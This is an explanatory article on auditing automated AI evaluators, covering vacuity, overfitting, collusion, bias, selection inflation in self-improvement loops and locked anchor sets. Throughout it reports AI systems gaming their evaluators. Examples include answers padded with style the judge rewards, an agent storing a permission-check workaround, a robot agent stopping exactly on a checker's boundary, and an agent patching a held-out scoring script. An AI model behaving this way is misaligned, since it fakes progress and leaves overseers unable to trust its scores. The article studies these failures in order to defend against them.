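# Auditing the evaluators that judge AI systems: vacuity, overfitting, collusion, bias and locked anchor examples

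## What an evaluator is and four ways it can fail

An evaluator is anything that turns an AI system's output into a score or a verdict. It may be a program that checks answers against a key, or another AI model. People still do some grading by hand, but they are slow and expensive, so a developer who wants ten thousand answers graded overnight will use software. Automated grading has spread well beyond research. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess the relevance of Bing search results. Automated evaluators make mistakes, as do the systems they grade, but an evaluator's mistakes are harder to notice because people rely on its scores to find mistakes.

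### Kinds of evaluator and their uses

A *judge* is a large language model used as an evaluator. The developer gives it an output and grading instructions, and it returns a grade. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, for example, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had judges score texts from 0 to 5 and counted 4 or more as acceptance. A *reward model* is usually also built on a language model, but its developers have trained it to output a single number, most often using records of which of two answers people preferred.

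A *rubric* breaks the grade into items. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria with weights from 1 to 5, another answers yes or no to each, and the score is the weighted share of yeses. A *composed metric* combines several smaller evaluators by fixed rules. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes one that Meta runs on conversations between businesses' AI agents and customers. Separate judges look for problems such as invented facts, skipped procedures and missing data, and a graph of AND, OR and precedence rules turns their answers into one outcome per conversation. Editing one of those rules can change the reported success rate even if the conversations stay the same. A *test suite* runs the output code instead of reading it and reports whether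 it passes the tests.

Developers use evaluators to measure a finished system, to select among versions of it, and to supply the reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its score. In a simple form of selection, coding agents edit their own code, run a test suite, keep the version that passes more tests, and repeat. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) builds on such agents. A judge whose scores decide which changes to a system are kept is called a *development judge*.

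An error that does little harm in measurement can do a great deal in selection and training. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its *true-positive rate*) and 30% of wrong ones (its *false-positive rate*), a system that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60%, with 45 points from its correct answers and 15 from its wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time gets 72%. The true difference of 20 points has shrunk to 12, but the better system still scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that whenever the judge has the same two error rates on both systems, it scales the true difference by a factor equal to the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.6.

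The proviso fails once somebody optimises the score. The 30% of wrong answers that the judge passed have something in common, say a confident, neatly laid out solution. Training on the judge's verdicts will produce more answers like these, since neat layout is easier to learn than arithmetic. The system that is right half the time can then reach a pass rate of 95% without getting one more answer right, and it would then outscore the system that is right 70% of the time. Picking the highest scorers from a hundred candidate versions has the same effect without any training, because it favours the versions that happen to write more neatly.

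Zhou (2026) observed this drift toward the judge's errors directly in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts about school mathematics and kept the original judge fixed. The share of wrong answers that judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give a hypothetical case with longer-lasting consequences. A coding agent finds a way round a permission check, and an evaluator that measures only task completion gives it a high score. The agent stores the workaround as a reusable skill, and later versions inherit it even if the evaluator stays the same.

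### Putting a number on an evaluator

Testing a judge by counting how often it agrees with trusted labels can be badly misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are good, a judge that accepts everything reaches 90% agreement without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Bad answers | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 |

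The judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Its true-positive rate is 90/90, or 1, and its false-positive rate is 10/10, also 1. *Discrimination* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here is 0: the verdict carries no information about quality. (Statisticians know the same quantity as Youden's J, and Luo and Gao call it net detection rate.)

*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement figure for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect from two graders who hand out verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate, then

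kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The labels are "good" in 90% of cases and the judge accepts every case, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

A judge that rejects 8 of the 10 bad answers and, by mistake, 12 of the 90 good ones agrees with the labels 86% of the time. That is *lower* than the agreement of the judge that accepts everything, but its discrimination is 0.67 and its kappa is 0.46. Anyone choosing by raw agreement would pick the useless judge. Collot and colleagues report a milder real case, in which two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85), but the first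 has higher discrimination (0.61 versus 0.49).

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common bad answers are. If the working judge grades 1,000 answers of which only 10 are bad, and its error rates stay the same, kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.09. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are unbalanced by design. The size of the correction for chance on real data also needs careful interpretation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a kappa near 0.48 for judges that match the human label 80–85% of the time on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. But the chance rate of one third that the paper gives for that benchmark would yield a kappa of 0.70 or more, so either the labels were less balanced than the paper describes or one of the figures is wrong. Discrimination doesn't depend on how common bad answers are, because it treats good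 and bad answers separately, but with only ten bad answers any estimate of the false-positive rate will be rough.

The *judge–truth gap* also matters when a system is being optimised. It is the share of outputs a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. In the table above, the judge that accepts everything has a gap of only 10 points, because only 10 answers were bad. On a set with 20 good answers in 100, the same judge would have a gap of 80 points, although its discrimination would still be 0.

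These figures all describe a judge at one time on one kind of material. Luo and Gao therefore re-estimate the judge's discrimination after any change to the product, the traffic, the grading guideline, or the judge's prompt or underlying model.

### Vacuity, overfitting, collusion and bias

An evaluator is *vacuous* when its verdict hardly depends on what it is judging. Suppose a metric for customer-service replies checks only for a greeting and a closing line. The system always writes both, so every reply passes, including those that never answer the customer's question. Two tests would expose the fault: the metric would show near-zero discrimination on labelled replies, and its verdict would stay the same if a reply were swapped for one to a different customer's question. A metric that rejects everything is just as vacuous. A metric can also become vacuous without anyone designing it that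 way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Grades the Grader?* that a metric evolved by an algorithm became vacuous when they removed the safeguards that tied it to trusted examples.

*Overfitting* can mean two separate failures, and a developer who avoids the first can still run into the second. In the first, the evaluator does well on the examples used to tune it but worse on new ones. For example, a developer rewrites a judge's prompt until it gives the right verdict on all 40 of her labelled examples, but it then gets only 27 of 40 new ones right. The drop in discrimination from the old examples to the new ones measures this overfitting. In the second, often called reward hacking, the system learns to score higher with the evaluator without getting better. For example, a chatbot in training starts to end its answers with an assurance that it has double-checked the result, because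 the judge passes such answers more often. Its pass rate rises from 70% to 90% while the share of correct answers stays at 60%. Tracking the judge–truth gap from version to version reveals this failure.

*Collusion* means evaluator errors that favour the system being judged because the two share an origin, training or interests. The term does not imply intent. Suppose a law firm uses the same model to draft summaries of contracts and to grade them. The model misreads a promise of "best efforts" as a guarantee when it drafts a summary, makes the same mistake when it grades the summary, and passes it. Auditors can test for collusion by comparing the evaluator's false-positive rate on bad outputs from the related system with its rate on comparably bad outputs from unrelated systems.

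*Bias* is a systematic shift in scores caused by a feature irrelevant to quality, such as an answer's length or its position in a pair. For example, a judge gives an essay 3.8, then 4.3 after someone pads it with two empty paragraphs, and it raises most other padded essays by a similar amount. To measure a bias, one changes only that feature and compares the scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with 20 texts. They left each text unchanged but added a note to the prompt saying that it was a revision and giving an attempt number and a randomly drawn earlier score below the pass mark. With the note, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the texts 0.41 points lower on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points.

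These failures can coexist, and they look alike on a dashboard. A pass rate of 95% may mean that the system is excellent, but it may also mean that the judge accepts everything, that the system has learned to exploit the judge's weak spots, that the two share a blind spot, or that the judge favours long answers and the system writes them. Testing the judge on bad answers from an older, unrelated system can help distinguish some of these causes. If the judge accepts those too, it is vacuous or close to it. If it rejects them, the problem is specific to the current system's answers, and the next step is to check the answers that system wrote before training, which would already show a shared blind spot but not a learned trick. One failure can also turn into another. A judge that passes any answer over 300 words may separate good answers from bad tolerably well while longer answers tend to be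 better, but once training has made every answer long, the same judge accepts everything.

Dietz and colleagues give a real example that fits the definitions of both collusion and overfitting. They took the search systems entered in a 2024 research competition, reordered their results using an LLM-based relevance grader called Umbrela, and then scored the reordered results with both Umbrela and human labels. The reordering improved the results as measured by the human labels. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela and only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels. This is collusion because the system and its evaluator shared a component, and overfitting because the reordering optimised the same score used to evaluate it. Choosing between the two terms seems unimportant, since independent human grading exposed the inflation in either case.

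*Drift*, a change over time in how an evaluator scores the same item, can also cause confusion. A judge that runs on another company's model can drift when that company updates the model, so a falling score may not mean that the product has become worse.

### Outer audits, and which examples can serve in one

An *outer audit* checks an evaluator, and the outputs it approved, using tasks and graders that have no part in the loop. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out that a held-out benchmark has independent tasks but may still lack an independent grader if it is scored by the same family of judges that guided development. New tasks do not help much if the grader makes the same errors as before.

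Many audits rely on labelled examples, which are outputs for which someone has already established the right verdict. The strength of the evidence they provide depends on how else the developer has used them. Developers use *tuning examples* to build or adjust an evaluator, whether by writing its prompt, training it or setting its pass mark. They use a *gating set* to decide whether a new version of an evaluator replaces the old one. *Locked anchors* are examples with trusted labels, fixed in advance and used only for auditing, never for tuning or for choosing between versions.

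Iacob and colleagues, whose method improves agents and their evaluators together, keep this kind of strict division. They use training results to guide edits, validation scores to choose which evaluator to keep, and the test split only after the search has ended. A separate final set is necessary because the validation set becomes less reliable as it is reused to choose between evaluators. If twenty versions of a judge compete on the same 100 examples, the winner will have won partly by luck, and its score on those examples will overstate how good it is. Locking the test file is not quite enough either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping related tasks and reworded variants in the same split, since a paraphrase of an audit item among the tuning examples reveals the item.

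Researchers use "anchor" for all three. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses an "anchor set" of 32 human-scored conversations to fit a correction to the judge's scores, and *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) puts human-scored answers into the judge's prompt as "calibration anchors". Both are tuning examples. The "ground-truth anchor" that Iacob and colleagues describe is a gating set. The "hidden anchor" in Zhou's experiments is a locked anchor. So is the anchor set that Li (2026) defines in *Who Drifted*, which consists of fixed items with frozen human labels, drawn before monitoring starts and kept out of calibration. Zhang and colleagues use the word both for ten examples that train their metric and for a held-out set that is never given to the metric. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the anchor is a fixed model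 against which a judge compares all the others, rather than a labelled example.

"Anchoring" is a separate concept. Psychologists use the word for the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, and Kapetanovic and colleagues use it for the effect of an earlier score on a judge. Zhou uses it for a judge so swayed by the answer it is shown that its supposedly independent solution follows that answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) warns of anchoring effects, then uses the word for a reference point in the next sentence, where it recommends a scored example that "anchors" the judge's scale. A locked anchor can't cause these effects because its trusted label never enters the judge's prompt.

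## How selection and shared bias inflate a score, and how often studies check

Chen and colleagues calculated how far luck alone can raise the winning score in a self-improvement loop where nothing improves. They also analysed how a bias shared by the audit's grader and the development judge inflates the score. They then coded 114 studies of self-improving systems to see how many had run the checks that would reveal either problem.

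### A loop in which nothing improves

Suppose a program is meant to improve a chatbot's prompt. It proposes one change at a time, scores the changed prompt on a fixed set of development tasks, and keeps the change if the new prompt outscores the current one, called the *incumbent*. The *null loop* is the case where none of the changes makes the chatbot any better or worse.

The scores will differ all the same, because each of them is the true quality plus an error. Since the true quality never changes, the incumbent is always the version with the luckiest error so far. The first proposal has a chance of 1/2 of being luckier than the original prompt. The next has to beat both of them, so its chance is 1/3, and proposal number i has a chance of 1/(i+1). Over N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is therefore

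1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(N+1).

That comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The log of such a run would look normal, with a few quick improvements early and rarer ones later.

The score also rises. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected rise after N useless proposals is σ times the expected maximum of N+1 standard normal draws, which is 2.51σ for 99 proposals. Suppose a chatbot solves half of all tasks of some kind and is scored on a development set of 100 such tasks. Its measured pass rate has a standard deviation of 5 points, so after 99 useless proposals the reported gain would average about 12.5 points. An audit whose errors average zero for every version would show an expected gain of zero. The rise is the same whether the loop tries the 99 proposals one after another or in a single batch.

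These figures assume that the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, so they never tie. Chen and colleagues offer them as a reference point, not a bound, because real loops break these assumptions. All versions face the same tasks, and two wordings of one prompt tend to fail on the same items. If the errors are perfectly correlated, every version gets the same score and the loop accepts nothing. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, somewhere between 0 and 1, the shared part of the error cancels out of every comparison and the expected rise is multiplied by √(1−ρ). A ρ of 0.75 cuts the rise from 12.5 points to about 6. The expected number of accepted changes stays the same at any ρ below 1, so that number can't show how large the illusory rise is.

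Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation by having Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small selection set. Another 600 questions per task were held out from the selection. In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when that set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With 16 questions, a single lucky answer adds about 6 points. Two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also produced inflated scores. With 16 validation questions, their validation scores overstated the gain by as much as 26 and 7 points respectively.

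The errors in these runs were indeed far from independent. Roughly half of the noise variance in the measured gains came from a component shared by all four rewrites in a round. But the null loop's other assumption, that proposals do no harm, was too optimistic. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite made the model worse.

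A loop fed with harmful proposals can make a system worse while its log shows improvement. Hu and Tang prove this for the case where every proposal does the same harm and every round uses fresh tasks. Most loops reuse their tasks, which may limit the decline because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat. With 16 questions, the measured gains of changes accepted against an incumbent that had itself won an earlier round were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh tasks. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. It could also make a loop reject real improvements, but their data don't settle whether it does.

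The simplest test for this kind of luck is to score the best candidates again. In a study of the Athanor system, cited by Chen and colleagues, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates with new random seeds. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

### An audit grader with the same weakness

Fresh tasks take care of luck, at least on average. They do nothing about a bias that the audit's grader has in common with the development judge. To show how much damage this can do, Chen and colleagues split the development judge's error into a systematic bias b and random noise. They write the audit's error as λb plus noise of its own. The coefficient λ measures how much of the judge's bias the audit's grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors have nothing to do with that bias and 1 if the auditor simply uses the same judge in the same way. If the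 audit's remaining noise averages zero for every system the loop can select, then in expectation

audited gain = true gain + λ × growth of the bias.

Suppose an insurer trains an assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies. The development judge gives higher scores to answers that cite a clause number, even if it is the wrong clause. During training, the assistant's answers improve by 3 points, but it also learns to cite clause numbers everywhere, which adds another 7 points and brings the gain in the development score to 10. The insurer then audits the assistant on new questions, with another company's model as the grader. That model has the same weakness in a milder form, with λ at 0.6, so the audit reports a gain of 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.2 points, more than twice the true gain.

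The new questions didn't remove the surplus of 4.2 points because the assistant cites clause numbers in answers to old and new questions alike. Using ten times as many questions would shrink the random part of the audit's error but leave the surplus unchanged, so the insurer would get a narrower confidence interval around a score that is still too high.

This inflation can also grow in a way that luck can't. In the null loop, going from 99 proposals to 1,000 raises the expected gain only from 2.5σ to about 3.2σ. If every accepted change adds at least δ to the bias, by contrast, the audit overstates the gain by at least λδ for each accepted change, so the excess grows steadily as the loop runs. (A real score has a ceiling, of course, and a bias may stop growing well before it gets there.)

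Model family alone doesn't determine λ, so an auditor can't count on getting it down to zero by choosing a judge from another family. Two judges from different companies can both favor long, confident answers, and two copies of the same model can share less bias if they get different prompts or tasks. Chen and colleagues point to Zhou's self-play experiments, in which judges from other families also accepted many of the wrong answers that the trained model had learned to present as correct.

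The insurer also cannot work out λ from its two scores. The development score rose by 10 points and the audit score by 7.2, and each of the following cases would produce exactly these numbers.

| True gain | Growth of the bias | λ | Development gain | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.6 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.72 | 10 | 7.2 |
| −4 | 14 | 0.8 | 10 | 7.2 |

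In the last row, the assistant has become worse. A third judge would not narrow the possibilities, because it would add its own unknown λ. The insurer needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias. Chen and colleagues list three candidates: a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts whose agreement with each other has been measured, and a fixed set of labelled examples. If the insurer's lawyers grade a sample of answers from before and after training and find a true gain of 3 points, the bias must have grown by 7 and λ is 4.2/7, or 0.6.

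If the lawyers check only answers written before training, the audit's grader could agree with them very well and still be easy to exploit later, because few of those answers may contain a pointless clause number. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's agreement with the reference on outputs produced after optimisation.

A single λ is a simplification, and the paper describes its model as linear and stylised. Judges have many biases, and two judges may share a bias toward citations but not one toward length. The relevant λ is the one for the bias the system exploits, and nobody knows in advance which bias that will be.

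One of the studies they discuss describes MASS, a system in which the same model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its results improved according to model judges, but its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. A shared bias would explain this, but so would tests that measure skills the loop never trained.

### Scores from a judge that changes

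Both arguments so far apply to a fixed development judge. Some loops also revise their judge between rounds, so scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Chen and colleagues call this *criterion drift*.

Suppose a judge gives the first version of a system 62 points. The loop then replaces that judge with a more lenient one, which gives the second version 70, so the score curve rises by 8 points. If the new judge would have given the first version 71, the whole rise came from the change of judge, and the system got slightly worse on the new judge's scale.

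A gating set like the one Iacob and colleagues use can show that a new judge is more accurate than the old one but, as Chen and colleagues point out, it doesn't make the two judges' scores comparable, so the 62 still can't be compared with the 70. To compare the two versions, researchers have to keep the first version's outputs and have the new judge grade them too. Even then, the comparison is subject to any bias in the new judge. For every change to an evaluator, Chen and colleagues also want researchers to record what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference.

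### Controls, and what each one leaves open

The most basic control is a final test on tasks that nobody has used to make any choice, including tuning settings or picking the best saved version. This removes the average effect of selection, but it may be too imprecise to be useful for a single run. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, their estimates of the gain were right on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points. An auditor with 64 questions could easily miss a true gain of 3 points, or find one where there was none.

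The remedy for a large λ is an independent grader, but independence is hard to prove. Chen and colleagues ask authors to at least state how the audit's grader is related to the development judge and to the system. If a grading panel includes the system's own evaluator, they ask for the results with and without it.

A researcher can also build a null loop on purpose, by running the whole procedure with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. If the real loop's development score rises by 12 points and the null loop's by 9, the 12 points are weak evidence of progress. A model given shuffled feedback can still make a real improvement, however, so the researcher should also score the null loop's final version on unused tasks before attributing all 9 points to luck. This control is worth running mainly when a loop scores many candidates. A study that claims only a better final system,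 and shows it on a protected test, doesn't need the control.

The remaining control changes the loop's acceptance rule so that a higher score alone is not enough. Suppose a candidate and the incumbent give different results on 20 of 100 tasks, and the candidate wins 14 and loses 6. Its score is 8 points higher, so a loop that keeps whatever scores better would accept it. But if the two were equally good, the candidate would have an even chance of winning each of the 20 tasks, and it would win 14 or more about 6% of the time. A loop that tests hundreds of candidates will produce many results like that by chance.

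*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns this coin-toss test into a promotion rule called REUSE. The user sets a limit on the chance of any false promotion during the run, and the rule divides that limit among all the comparisons the run might involve. With a limit of 5% and eight candidates per round, each candidate in the first round gets a 0.16% share, and candidates in later rounds get less. The candidate with 14 wins out of 20 would not be promoted. The model that proposes candidates receives only the promotion decisions, so it can't adapt later candidates to the scores on individual tasks.

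One test of REUSE used 200-round runs in which a language model adjusted a machine-learning program for classifying forest cover. With an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, the simple rule of promoting the best candidate led to about 390 promotions over 30 runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on a large held-out set. REUSE made about 96 promotions, all of which were improvements.

The final systems still improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. Hu and Tang likewise found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat simple acceptance over whole runs. So a strict promotion rule seems to give a more accurate record of what worked, but not necessarily a better system. REUSE's guarantee also covers only the score. If the score comes from a biased judge, REUSE certifies only that the system now scores higher with that judge.

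### How often studies make these checks

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 papers, 106 of which appeared on or after 1 September 2026. After removing surveys, position papers, pure theory and papers that never ran a loop, they had 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. They read each study in full and recorded 30 items about it.

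It is important to read whole papers because they often disclose only in an appendix that the test tasks were also used to pick a checkpoint. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) mapped 1,250 papers, but it sorted them mostly by keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, with a single annotator making corrections, and it describes its collection as "a sample, not a census". A survey of that kind can show which topics are popular, but it will often miss details such as how a checkpoint was picked.

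Of the 90 studies, 81 (90%) report some evaluation beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60%) report one on tasks that played no part in any selection. Of the 27 that meet only the first condition, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to make choices, 5 held out only part of the headline result, and 8 don't explain how the two sets of tasks relate.

Far fewer studies check whether the loop would work a second time. Only 20 of the 90 (22%) ran the full loop at least twice and audited the results, while 66 report a single run or give no number. Cost is one likely reason, since a run may involve training models or thousands of agent sessions. But a single run can't show whether the method is reliable or the result was luck. Seventeen studies (19%) use null controls, and 17 use promotion rules that allow for noise.

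Among twenty well-known works on self-improvement, nearly all from outside the search and coded the same way, 45% included tests on unused tasks and 25% included audited reruns, so the weakness isn't limited to papers that use the fashionable phrase.

The 60% is probably too high, judging from a check of the coding. An AI assistant did the first round of coding. A human coder, who could not see the assistant's codes, then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader went back to the papers and settled each disagreement without knowing who had assigned which code. This reader sided with the human 174 times and with the AI-assisted coding 3 times.

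The first pass matched the settled codes 81% of the time, but its errors did not cancel out. The next table gives the results for the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the census.

| Item | AI-assisted first pass | After human coding and a third reader |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for selection | 66% | 41% |
| Headline result relies at least partly on the development signal | 28% | 45% |
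| Two or more audited reruns | 17% | 14% |
| Null control | 7% | 28% |
| Claimed scope goes beyond what the study tested | 17% | 55% |

The assistant gave the studies too much credit on most of these items and missed many of their null controls. It did well on reruns, which mostly require checking whether a number appears in the paper, but badly on items that call for judgement. Among the 22 studies in the sample that call their own system recursive self-improvement, 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection and 14% audited two or more reruns, compared with the 60% and the 22%. The 45% and 14% rest on few studies, but a human has checked them. For most of the others, Chen and colleagues clarified the coding rules and had the assistant recode the affected items. No human reviewed those results one by one, except for a separate set of comparisons between improvement methods.

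The human coding also has limits. Only one person settled the disagreements, and that person may have read the rules the same way as the human coder. Nobody re-examined the 723 codes on which the human and the assistant agreed, so any error they shared would remain.

The census can't supply a value for λ, because the codes record the type of grader in each audit but not whether its errors are independent. The types do show where shared errors are a risk. In 65 of the 90 studies, a program or an answer key can decide what is correct, and 57 of those used only such checks for the audit. The other 25 involve open-ended outputs. Of these, 1 relied on human raters alone, 4 on a model judge from another family, and 15 on a mixture, which in some cases included the system's own evaluator. The remaining 5 had no audit. In 34 of the 90 studies, a model's judgement, often the system's own, helped determine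 which changes to keep. In 14, the system altered its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed external reference to constrain the changes.

Of the 114 studies, 24 report development gains that their own audit confirmed only in part or not at all. This share is not a failure rate, because 64 of the other 90 studies don't pair development scores with an audit in a way that could show a divergence, and in 6 of the 24 the problem concerned a baseline or a rejected variant rather than the proposed method.

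Some cases are stronger evidence than others. A coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks that guided its evolution but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Some of that difference may reflect harder tasks. The evidence is clearer in a robotics project whose loop accepted a change only after replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed the target task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object used a spherical boundary around it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary. Held-out tasks also failed as a safeguard in a study of a research agent called AIDE², because the evolved agent had patched one of the scripts that scored them.

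## How to build a locked anchor set and what it can detect

Examination boards were checking their markers long before language models were used as judges, and developers of AI evaluators can borrow much from their methods. A national exam needs hundreds of markers, and the board must find out while they are still working whether each one keeps to the standard.

### Seeds, old papers and common questions

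British exam boards check most on-screen marking by *seeding*. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes the method. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some of the students' answers and agree on a "definitive mark" for each. The software mixes these seeds into every marker's queue, typically at a rate of about 5%. Markers don't know which answers are seeds and can't see the definitive marks. Those whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. According to Tes, a British magazine for teachers, boards may also re-mark the answers already marked by someone who keeps failing these checks.

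In 2015, markers gave exactly the definitive mark to 95% of physics seeds, and their errors were split about evenly between too generous and too severe. But Rhead and colleagues point out that a question worth many marks could show 100% agreement just because all its seeds are blank answers. They want seeds across the whole range of marks, and they warn that a board could make its marking look better by dropping the seeds that markers often fail. The definitive mark can also be wrong, and one sign of this is that most markers give a different one. *Estimation of inter rater reliability* (2013) traced some of the variation on papers with long answers to such cases.

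A programme that reports trends also needs to check whether this year's scorers are as strict as earlier ones. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) does this in its national survey of what pupils know by having current scorers rescore a pool of old answers that an earlier team scored. For questions worth two or three points, NCES expects the agreement between the teams to be within 8 percentage points of the agreement within the earlier team. Under an older rule, described in NCES's *t statistics*, scoring stopped if the average difference between new and old scores, divided by its standard error, was outside ±1.5. With large samples, this rule raised a false alarm about 15% of the time. NCES could tolerate this because an alarm usually led only to a discussion or some retraining.

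The way old answers are sampled can make a new scoring team look more lenient than the old one when it is not. Suppose 900 of 1,000 essays deserve a pass, and scorers in both years misjudge 10% of the good essays and 10% of the bad ones. The earlier team passed 820 essays and failed 180, and half of those 180 were good. The agency now has the new team rescore 100 essays that passed and 100 that failed. The new team passes about 89 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the pass rate on these 200 essays rises from 50% to about 70%, although both teams are equally strict. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) mentions balanced designs like this as one of the usual choices. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) showed that both the agreement rate and the t statistic can mislead when the sample is drawn this way, and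 that the problem also affects automated scoring engines. Reweighting the answers corrects the expected values, but the usual significance levels may still be wrong.

Boards also have to compare students who took different versions of a test. The student with the higher score may not be the better one if her version was easier (Kolen, 1988). One of the designs listed in *Educational Measurement* (2026) puts a block of common questions, called an anchor test, into both versions. Suppose this year's students and last year's both average 60 points, but this year's average 15 of the 20 common questions right and last year's average 12. This year's students are stronger, so their version must have been harder, and the board adjusts the scores to account for this.

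Written answers complicate this because the raters may have changed as well. *Rater Comparability Scoring and Equating* explains that a board that reuses such a test must have its current raters rescore the old answers, and can then use those scores as the link. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008) tried a link of this kind in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* and found that its error was similar to that of a design based on equivalent groups of students.

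Most of this carries over to AI judges. Trusted graders fix the labels beforehand, the judge receives the anchors unlabelled and in the same form as live outputs, and the developer decides in advance what deviation will take the judge out of service. In some respects, an AI judge is easier to check than a person. It keeps no memory between calls unless someone gives it one, so it can grade the same anchors every week without recognising them. It can also grade them all in minutes, so the developer can run the whole set whenever the judge's prompt or model changes.

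But exam boards also use seeds for teaching, and a developer who puts a failed anchor into the judge's prompt turns it into a tuning example. A system in training also changes its answers to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which students don't do halfway through a marking season. Human drift also tends to be slow. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's summary of its own research, estimates a total effect of less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. A judge's scoring can change far more than that overnight if its supplier replaces the model.

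### What goes into the set

The insurer whose assistant learned to cite clause numbers everywhere could build its anchor set from five kinds of answers.

| Kind of anchor | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | A correct and complete answer | The judge has become too strict or rejects everything |
| Clear failure | An answer to a different customer's question | The judge accepts almost anything |
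| Borderline case | A correct answer that leaves out a rare exception | The judge's pass mark has moved slightly |
| Plausible but wrong | A fluent answer with a clause number and the wrong deductible | The judge rewards style |
| Recent output | Answers from the version now in training | The system has learned to exploit the judge |

Most judges would get a perfect score on a set made up only of clear cases. Such a set can still catch a judge that has broken down, but it can't detect a slight change in strictness, because few clear cases lie near the pass mark. The practitioner blog post *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* (tianpan.co) recommends a few dozen examples for each quality the judge scores, spread over the whole range, with some close enough to the pass mark that a one-point shift would flip the verdict.

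A large share of the bad anchors should be plausible but wrong answers. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that read transcripts of AI agents at work. They worry most about cases where an agent identifies the customer, explains its plan and politely confirms a booking that never went through. A judge that reads only the conversation can easily pass such a transcript.

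Irrelevant features should be equally common among good and bad anchors. If 40 of 50 good anchors are long and only 10 of 50 bad ones are, a judge that accepts every long answer and rejects every short one will have a discrimination of 0.6. With 25 long answers in each group, its discrimination would be 0.

The developer can add recent outputs to a locked anchor set in dated batches, freezing each batch before any judge grades it so that the anchors are still fixed in advance. Each batch should be a random sample of the system's current outputs. If the developer collects only answers that the current judge got wrong, that judge will look worse than it is, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

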